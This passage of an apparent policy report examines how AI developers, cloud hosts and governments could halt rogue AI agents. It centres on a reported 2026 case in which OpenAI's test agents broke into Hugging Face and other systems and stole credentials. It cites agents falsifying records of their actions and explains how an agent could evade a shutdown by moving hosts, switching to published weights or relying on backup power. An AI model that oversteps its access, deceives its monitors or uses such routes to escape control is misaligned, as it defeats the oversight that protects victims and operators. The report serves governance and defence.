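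OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that the companies first communicated around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not list them. The date of first contact may be one of them, or Reuters' sources may not have counted a routine enquiry.

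The stolen credentials linked OpenAI's agents to the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face users' credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. It also said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account that OpenAI had found. The public accounts do not show when Hugging Face first saw the server's name. If it was before 20 July, Hugging Face had a strong clue and either missed it or assumed, correctly in a sense, that the server was another of the attackers' victims.

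Concentration might have helped Hugging Face identify the source of the attack, because few companies can run tens of thousands of advanced agents at once and Hugging Face could have called them all on 13 July. But several of them would have been plausible sources. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI might also have denied involvement in good faith, since four days later it still thought of itself as a possible victim.

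Hugging Face could have asked the main developers a more specific, easier question by sending them a list of the credentials it knew attackers had used, scrambled so that others could compare but not use them. On 10 July, the agents had posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials to their message board, which was on OpenAI's server, so OpenAI could have searched its servers for a match. That would probably have halted the agents several days earlier. The method would fail against an agent that kept stolen credentials off its operator's servers, or one whose operator was too obscure for anyone to think of contacting.

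### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page quickly.

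On 27 June, the new rule would have required staff to justify letting the test run, rather than justify stopping it. They already knew the alert was genuine, so if it had been severe enough to page them, they should have paused the test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 19 July, the rule would have allowed about an hour from detection to pause. The agents read OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

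OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found many agents that tried to falsify the record of their actions, but these agents didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when it had already improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. Future agents may misbehave in ways the monitors do not recognise. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff on call decided not to.

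Pausing an internal test also does fairly little harm, since it delays research but no hospital or bank loses a service. OpenAI would find the same rule much harder to apply to a model with a billion users, because pausing it on a false alarm could do more harm than half an hour of misbehaviour.

OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests across the company by agent, type of work or type of test. These tools might have shortened the ten days between the first stop and the last. They would not have helped Hugging Face, which couldn't stop the agents at their source and didn't know whom to ask.

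### Three months before Australia heard

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

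Hugging Face had detected its intruders and announced the attack, so OpenAI's staff had something to compare with their own findings. A victim that has noticed nothing depends entirely on the operator to report the attack. Until then, the victim has little reason to change its passwords, check what the agent copied, or save records it would normally delete after a few weeks. A three-month delay can therefore do harm even if the agent stopped on the first day.

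Such a delay can arise because the operator is slow to discover what its agent did or slow to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the first kind of delay, but the second requires a deadline for notification. OpenAI's August plan includes clarifying who makes decisions about notifying affected parties, but it sets no time limit for notifying them.

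## When a cloud company cuts off a customer: Parler and an Israeli military unit

In July 2026, apparently no host noticed what OpenAI's agents were doing on its computers. But hosts do sometimes cut off a customer once they learn of a problem. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, in January 2021, and Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. Both customers were organisations run by people rather than misbehaving AI systems, but the cases show roughly how fast a host can act and what a customer does next.

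### Parler's five weeks offline

Parler had run its apps and website on AWS since 2018. AWS said it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. After supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Parler had a backlog of some 26,000 posts that it admitted might encourage violence. On 9 January, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend the account at 11:59 PM Pacific time the next day, which gave Parler between one and two days' notice. AWS cut Parler off on the night of 10 January, which took the whole network offline. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) gives these dates.

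Parler sued the next morning and asked the court to make AWS restore service while the case went on. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the request on 21 January. The contract did contain a 30-day clause, but the next clause let AWS end the agreement "immediately upon notice" if it had grounds to suspend the customer, and any breach was grounds for suspension. Parler did not deny that some of the posts broke AWS's rules. It also accused AWS of conspiring to help Twitter, but the judge found hardly any evidence of this. The ruling decided only whether AWS had to restore service during the lawsuit.

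AWS did not need a court's permission to act, and Parler stayed offline while the judge considered its request for an urgent order. Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction" but conceded that money could make up for much of the harm, which weakened its case. An AI company on similar terms would probably fare no better, but the largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts and may have secured more notice before a suspension.

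On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones page, which it ran through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). The network returned on 15 February, hosted by SkySilk, a little-known American company. Amazon's decision doesn't fully explain the five-week outage, because Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores. Parler was notorious by then, and many suppliers didn't want to work with it, a problem that an AI agent renting a server under an unremarkable company name would not have.

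### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's later story, reports that the collection held up to 8,000 terabytes in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that an earlier internal review had found no breach of the company's commitments. After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired a law firm to look again.

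Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the result to staff on 25 September, seven weeks after the article. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including their cloud storage and AI services. The ministry kept its other services, including cybersecurity.

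The investigators read Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, but never opened the unit's files. They could learn how much storage the ministry was using and where, but not what was in it. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources knew things that Microsoft could not check without breaking its privacy promises. The Decoder pointed out in June 2026 that the investigation ended without anyone at Microsoft examining the data.

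The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's sources said that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. CBS News repeated the claim but attributed it to the Guardian, so its report isn't independent confirmation. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local reporters that the cut-off did no operational damage and that they had backed up the data before it. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but their account fits the other reports.

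Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, mentions the planned move only by citing "public reporting at the time". Microsoft could presumably have seen thousands of terabytes leaving its data centre. But it had not yet decided that the customer had done anything wrong, and keeping a government's data because of a newspaper article would have been drastic.

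Seven weeks is a reasonable time for a fair investigation, but it also gives the customer ample time to leave. A host that suspected an AI agent was dangerous would need to stop it first and investigate afterwards. AWS's contract with Parler would have allowed that, but acting before investigating risks cutting off an innocent customer.

In October 2026, a year after the cut-off, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the withdrawal was complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, because of a dispute over authenticating six recordings. The claim rests on this single report from a small outlet.

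Berger expects security agencies to avoid private hosts, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common. An AI developer might likewise run its models on its own computers, as Google does, so that no outside host could cut it off.

### Four ways to stop a customer

AWS cut off Parler completely, while Microsoft disabled only some of the services an Israeli military unit used. Cloud hosts have several ways to restrict a customer, and these differ in how much they leave running.

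| Tool | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account or subscription | All the services in it | The customer's accounts elsewhere |
| Revoking credentials | Access to whatever the cancelled keys opened | Programs already running, and keys from other companies |
| Isolating a machine from the network | Contact with anything outside the machine | The program on the machine |
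| Removing a hosted model | Requests to that model through the host | The same model at other hosts, and agents that can switch to another model |

Suspending a customer's account is the simplest way to stop an AI agent, but it can also stop a hospital's booking system if both run in that account. Microsoft could cut off only some of its customer's services because they were in separate subscriptions. If a customer gives each agent its own account, the cloud company can later halt one agent without stopping the customer's other services.

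Network isolation is often the better choice when the host isn't sure what is happening on a machine. The host changes its network rules so the machine can't send or receive anything. An agent that relies on a model at another company then gets no further instructions. If the model is on the same machine, it can keep producing text, but the text can't reach anyone. Isolation also preserves the machine's memory and disk for investigators, and the host can easily undo it, so a mistake does less harm. Isolation doesn't stop programs that the agent has already started elsewhere.

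A host can remove a particular model only if it knows where the model is. If the host sells access to the model through its own interface, as Amazon does with Claude, it can withdraw that model by name. But if a customer has copied a model onto rented machines, the host has no list of what the machines are running and may have to stop them.

### Why a host cannot see what a machine is computing

A rented machine is private partly by design. The host supplies processing power, memory, storage and a network connection, and the customer installs the software. Customers usually encrypt their network traffic and often their stored files, sometimes with keys the host doesn't hold. Some newer chips also encrypt the data in a machine's memory while the machine is running, so even the host's administrators can't read it. Banks and hospitals want this protection, and hosts advertise it.

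The host can still measure from outside how many chips a customer rents, how busy they are, how much data the machines send, and to which addresses. From this it can often guess the kind of work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy in sync for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the load on a model that serves users rises and falls with their requests. The purpose of the work is much harder to guess, because a model does the same sort of arithmetic whether it is looking for flaws in a bank's software to fix them or to exploit them to steal from the bank.

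Contracts also limit what a host can inspect. Microsoft might have been able to open some of the Israeli files, but it had promised customers that it would not look at their content in this type of investigation. Nearly all customers benefit from that promise, so a host that broke it to search for rogue agents would harm many customers and catch very few agents. A host usually has to rely on a tip from someone who has seen the damage.

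### Response plans and phone lines

Two years before the Microsoft case, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed in *Deployment corrections* that AI developers, hosts and governments prepare together for such tips. Their paper is mainly about developers, who can respond to a dangerous model by blocking some users, limiting how often people can use it, removing a feature, banning certain uses or shutting it down. An appendix on hosts draws on unpublished work by the researcher Lennart Heim.

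The appendix recommends a shared plan that records, for each kind of incident, what information each party has, what it can switch off, what it is responsible for, when it must tell the others, and how the parties reach a decision. A "phone line" between hosts and law enforcement would let police alert the right company quickly, and developers would have hotlines to regulators. Developers would also agree on backups in advance with customers such as emergency services, and contact those customers first.

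O'Brien and colleagues use an invented incident to show why a plan is useful. At 1 AM, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power for a task. When complaints about its answers pass a preset limit, all but a few essential customers automatically lose access. By 5 AM, the security team understands that something has hacked the requests, but the chief executive is asleep. The plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without waiting for the chief executive, and the team alerts its contacts in government and at the hosts.

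The hypothetical company knows which model is misbehaving and who hosts it. Hugging Face knew neither in July, so a phone line would have helped only if someone at the other end could have traced the attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models could mark their output with a watermark or signature, but they acknowledge that tracing an incident to a host needs more work. An agent's commands to another computer are often short and ordinary, which leaves little room for a watermark.

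Governments and companies have adopted parts of this. Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law creates a limited line of contact from developers to the state, but it leaves out the hosts. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, which could become part of a shared plan because it would help them agree on when to act.

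Since the Israeli case, Microsoft has been tightening its reviews of national-security contracts before signing them, and employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously. Anonymous reporting may matter more for detection, because staff who work with a customer can know things that billing records don't contain.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks must check who their customers are before opening an account for them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that hosts do the same for large or risky customers, such as a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. If something went wrong, the host could quickly tell the authorities who was renting a machine.

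Lawmakers have struggled to make this a legal duty. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. More than a year later, the rule was still a proposal. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that went further. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train one of the largest models, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly.

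Identity checks would help most against a criminal who rents machines under a false name, and less against an agent that misuses an honest customer's account. OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's application, so even a perfect identity check would have led investigators to another victim. In the Brown University paper's hypothetical case, the firm behind the agent is real and pays its bills.

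Thresholds are another weakness. A limit of 1,000 chips, or of enough power to train a very large model, makes sense for finding training runs, but a customer who only wants to run a finished model can stay far below it.

### Moving a model that already exists

Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in November 2025, gives an idea of how far below. It is an earlier model in the same series as Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic compared with Fable 5. It has about a trillion weights, most of them stored in half a byte each, and takes up roughly 594 gigabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, 141 per chip, which is enough for the model and its working data. Many companies rent these servers by the hour. Newer models may need more, but Hugging Face ran a strong open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers during its July investigation.

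Training the model takes far more. A common rule of thumb is that training needs six arithmetic operations for each active weight and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the eight-chip server would need about 30 years. To finish in a month, a developer would need some 2,800 chips, joined by a network fast enough for them to work together. If a host cut the run off, the developer would have to find another cluster of that size, and few companies have one to spare. The server that runs the finished model is much easier to replace.

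Copying the model is easier still, and takes about eight minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre. Unit 8200's recordings were up to 13,000 times larger, and the unit reportedly moved them in days.

One server can run a few agents, but it can't serve millions of people. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large deployments run on big cloud companies' machines, partly because these are usually the cheapest. A host can therefore seriously damage a popular service by cutting it off, as Amazon did to Parler, even if the service eventually comes back. This is less effective against an agent that only needs to keep working, since a single server can run it.

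Relocation also depends on who has the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an agent built on one can move its software to a new host but must still send requests to an authorised copy of the model. The model's developer can cancel the agent's access key wherever the agent is hosted. The agent would escape that control only if someone stole the weights or switched it to a model with published weights.

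Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that publishing a model's weights "causes irreversible proliferation". Anyone may have downloaded a copy, and no host or developer can recall them all. Keeping weights secret delays the spread of an ability more than it prevents it, because training gets cheaper. In Pilz and colleagues' example, training an image-recognition model to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

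## Ordering a halt: legal powers and the option of cutting electricity

AWS and Microsoft cut off Parler and the Israeli unit under their own contracts, without a government order. If a developer or host refuses to stop a harmful AI system, someone with legal authority has to compel them. In the United States, it is unclear who that would be. Perez, whose legal study covers the period up to October 2026, found that Congress had not set up any federal system for halting AI. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but they don't let officials stop an AI system.

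Officials have so far used whatever powers they had. The Commerce Department used export rules to restrict Fable 5, on doubtful legal grounds. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest, at a government request that rested only on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Fable 5 directive recognises the risks of AI agents but, as Perez points out, doesn't specify who may order a halt. Improvising like this can work when a company wants to stay on good terms with Washington, but it would probably work less well against a firm that expected to win in court.

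### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the government would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

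The Secretary of Homeland Security would have the power to order a halt, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident counts if, outside structured testing, an AI system:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
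- does something its developer or operator did not intend, and thereby kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The bill's text extends the power well beyond the case described in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, in which a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. Only the second item sets a minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the last item could cover an office agent that deletes a colleague's files to finish its task sooner. The Secretary would therefore have a lot of discretion, limited mainly by a requirement that the action ordered be proportionate to the incident.

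The power applies only after an incident has happened, so an official with strong evidence that people were about to misuse a model could not use it. The government's worry about Fable 5 in June was roughly that people would misuse it. Nobody accused the model of killing anyone, hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own, so the bill would probably not have authorised the halt.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either. It excludes structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, though a lawyer could argue that they left the test when they reached the internet. The bill also applies only to AI systems that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the intrusion. An order about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells and which also took part, would have had a firmer basis. Leaving out unreleased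 models is a large gap because developers run their newest and least understood models internally first.

### Which companies the bill would cover

The bill applies to a company only if it operates a covered AI system or a product that contains one, offers that system to other people through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates' revenue. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill to major developers and builders of AI systems.

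The bill would not cover a host that only rents out machines, because the host does not operate the models on them. A cloud company that sells a model through its own interface, as Amazon does with Claude, probably would be covered if it earned enough from those sales. Amazon could then be subject to an order as a seller of Claude, but not for renting machines to a customer who runs a different model on them.

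The bill could still affect hosts indirectly. A developer required to be able to stop its model would need a way to stop copies on other companies' computers. Anthropic would presumably contractually require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to remove a model when asked, as they did voluntarily in June. The bill also requires the Secretary to update the definitions every year, so a later rule might cover hosts, though a host might challenge it for stretching the definition too far.

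The thresholds leave out some of the harder cases. The hypothetical culprit in the Brown University paper is a mid-sized firm, which would be unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent. The computing threshold also excludes some strong open-weight models. Training Kimi K2 took an estimated two million chip-hours, or about 30 years on one eight-chip server, which would cost about $6 million at $3 per chip-hour. Failed experiments and later training would add to the cost, but the total could easily stay below $100 million. Even if the model met the threshold, an order to its developer would not stop the copies that other people had downloaded.

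### Appeals and penalties

A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must comply in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Requiring immediate compliance is sensible in an emergency because a dangerous system could do more damage during a long hearing. But the official who gave the order also conducts the first review, and the bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order, even though a company that won in court after two months might have lost its customers by then.

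A company that defies an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, with up to $2 million a day for other violations. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the model. The penalty would deter the largest developers much less. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google alone average about $45 million a day over the life of the contract, so it might find a long halt more expensive than the fine. The threat of a court order would probably matter more. The bill lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue, and a company that disobeys a judge risks contempt.

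The bill covers the aftermath of an order fairly well. The company must preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA must then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. But the bill does not specify when the model may return or what the developer must show first. In June, Anthropic and the government had to work that out as they went along.

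The bill is now H.R. 9917 in the US House of Representatives. It was still a proposal when Feldgoise and colleagues reviewed ideas for kill switches in mid-November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### A bill blocked in the Senate and an order in California

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the companies would decide when to use it, so the bill would not give the government the power to order a halt. The bill is aimed at sellers of models, not owners of the computers that run them.

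On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, blocking the request. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, and Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Paul as saying it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a day on the Senate floor.

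Paul's question about doctors is a reasonable response to a broad mandate. If a hospital depends on software, adding an off switch creates a new way for the hospital to lose it. Cloudflare's kill switch disrupted websites in this way in December 2025. Lieu's bill largely avoids this problem because it applies only to very large systems and requires the government to consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

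Neither bill had much chance of passing quickly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three AI bills before the Senate had no timetable for a vote. The day before Paul's objection became news, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the time to act before the November elections had essentially run out. Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" for regulation among Senate Republicans.

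Two days after the Senate dispute, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that his office said would "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". A governor's order directs state agencies and generally cannot impose new duties on private companies, so a requirement for developers or hosts would still need a law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to hosts more directly than either of the federal bills.

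### Stop buttons in Europe, South Korea and Britain

Other governments have also written stopping into law or considered doing so, but they mean quite different things by it.

| Measure | Who decides on a stop | When | Does it reach hosts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Only if they also sell a covered model | Proposed |
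| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | When the company judges it necessary | Aimed at sellers of models | Blocked in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, stop requirement | The person overseeing the system | Left to that person | Not as hosts | Law |
| South Korea's emergency shutdown | Government agencies | Urgent danger to life or health | Probably | Law |
| British amendment | The government | A dire emergency | Yes, it covers data centres | Not adopted |

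The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Whoever oversees that use controls the button. An employer could stop its screening software, for example, but the underlying model would keep answering everyone else's requests. Perez criticises the requirement for not specifying who may stop a system, what counts as a safe state, and who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

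A separate part of the AI Act comes closer to an official power to halt a model. It lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. Because this power is aimed at developers, the Commission would still depend on them to get their models removed from other companies' clouds.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of a central government agency request an emergency stop to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The power covers companies that develop or use "intelligent information technology", which the law defines to include cloud computing as well as AI, so a cloud host could probably receive a request. The trigger is easier to understand than the American bill's, and an agency can act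 before anyone is hurt. But the power wouldn't obviously apply to an AI agent that was emptying bank accounts or copying private files, since those harms are not physical.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in May 2026 that would have let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly reports that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter rules, supported the amendment, arguing that Britain could not be truly sovereign over AI without the ability to shut it down. In September, the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

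Of these measures, the amendment would have applied most directly to hosts, but it would have given Britain less control than its supporters suggested. Turning off a data centre near London stops only the copies of a model running there, and British customers can often still reach copies in Ireland or Virginia. To cut off access to those copies, the government would have to get the developer to cooperate or block the traffic at the border. If an agent attacked a British hospital from a server in Virginia, the British government could not turn off the server and could only ask the US government for help.

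### Seven binding requirements among forty

Perez examined forty laws and other AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None of the forty fully covers how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, and when the system may run again.

More laws would solve only part of the problem. Perez also studied reports of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories classified independently under rules set in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after sorting, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for harms to people's finances or to public information was usually legal authority or an institution able to use it. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical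 ability to stop the system.

The 80% figure probably makes stopping harmful AI look rarer than it is, because an incident may never reach a public database if an engineer notices the problem and turns the system off in two minutes. The difference between kinds of harm is more informative, though it depends on how well the two models judged what would have been possible. That difference suggests that a new power to issue orders would do little against agents unless the companies receiving the orders had already built and tested ways to carry them out.

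Perez therefore recommends a duty to maintain the means of halting an agent at each point where someone could do so, and an emergency power to give orders to infrastructure companies, including hosts. This seems to suit agents better than the House bill does, because an agent's model, software and credentials can each be at a different company. It would also cost more, because every host would have to build and test the controls, even though many would never receive an order.

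Authority and a working switch are not enough if nobody decides to use them. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and became caught in an escalator. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. An official deciding whether to halt an AI system would have much weaker evidence than those riders had, and much more reason to fear being wrong.

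Some companies are trying to remove that hesitation by automating shutdowns. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown could happen long before a Secretary had finished consulting two other departments. But it could only stop systems that OpenAI controls, and it would have to be accurate enough that staff did not keep disabling it.

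### Why officials could not simply cut the power

Cutting the electricity is the last step in the Brown University paper's series of escalating responses. The option is attractive because computers cannot run without power, however capable their software is. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States needed to stop an escaped AI system this way tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly.

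The paper concentrates on a fairly narrow range of emergencies, in which a moderately dangerous AI system is running on identifiable hardware, but its developer won't stop it, can't stop it, or has lost control of the tools for doing so. People may also fail to agree in time that control has been lost. In less serious cases, where a person is misusing a system or it has simply broken, officials can order its owner to act. If civilisation is at stake, officials might well ignore the legal obstacles.

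The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's physical location, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the agent is hard partly because an electricity company's records list buildings, not AI systems. A victim may have a network address that leads to a host, but only the host is likely to know which building and server that address belongs to. A host willing to share this information could usually turn off the server itself. Officials would therefore want a power cut mainly when the host was uncooperative or compromised, which is also when they would have the most trouble identifying the building to disconnect.

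Cutting a data center's electricity is legally difficult, starting with the utility's usual duty to serve any customer who pays. Utilities do disconnect customers for unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but a manager asked to cut power because of a rogue AI would reasonably ask for a legal document first. The data center may also contain the servers of dozens of other companies, some of which might sue.

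Colgan and colleagues therefore think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms will not act voluntarily. They consider cutting power from the grid a weak backstop at best. American courts can move quickly, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the harm would be immediate and irreparable.

A court can help to halt harmful software even when nobody has identified the person behind it. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the US government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of computers infected with malicious software, and send the infected machines a command that stopped the program. The government did not know the operators' names and sued them as "John Does". But investigators had to work out how Coreflood operated before they went to court, and Coreflood did not rewrite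 itself in response. If an AI agent changed its methods every hour, the facts in the application could be out of date by the time the judge signed the order.

The paper criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This is only partly fair to the House bill, which would require companies to maintain working controls and let inspectors check them. The criticism is accurate about electricity, since the bill does not mention utilities, backup generators or access to buildings, and its orders can go only to companies that meet the revenue threshold.

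### Data centres that leave the grid by themselves

Data centre operators expect the grid to fail sometimes, and they spend heavily to make sure their customers don't notice. An uninterruptible power supply, essentially a large set of batteries with electronics that switch over in a fraction of a second, sits between the grid and the servers. The batteries typically last several minutes, and diesel generators usually need less than a minute to start, reach a steady speed and take over the load.

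Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. A well-documented incident in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 shows how quickly a large group of data centres can switch to backup power. A protective device failed on a high-voltage power line. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, which caused six brief faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lowered the local voltage for less than a tenth of a second.

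About 60 data centres responded to the faults by switching to their own backup power. Together they had been using about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear power station with one or two reactors. Their equipment did this automatically, without any order, to protect the servers from bad power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid, found in its review that some of the power supplies counted disturbances. After three within a minute, they switched to backup and stayed there until someone reconnected them by hand. So although the faults ended in less than a minute and a half, many of the data centres stayed off the grid for much longer.

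If a utility cut off a data centre to halt an AI agent, the same backup power equipment would keep the agent running.

The incident also disrupted the grid, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. The sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand pushed up voltage and frequency across the area, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The grid kept working, but if a government didn't know which data centres held the agent and disconnected many large ones at once, it could cause a blackout for uninvolved people. Disconnecting them in planned stages would be safer for the grid but slower.

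### How long the fuel lasts

Many data centres store enough diesel for one or two days at full load and have contracts for further deliveries. A diesel generator burns a little over a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour. For a data centre using 100 megawatts, the sums are:

100,000 kilowatts × 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour = 27,000 litres an hour

27,000 litres × 48 hours ≈ 1.3 million litres

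A road tanker carries perhaps 30,000 litres, so the site would need about one tanker every hour to keep running after its own fuel ran out. Police could easily stop that many lorries. Cutting the grid connection and blocking the road would halt a large data centre in about two days. That delay might be acceptable if an agent were doing slow damage from a known building, but the method would be of little use against one that can do most of its damage in an afternoon.

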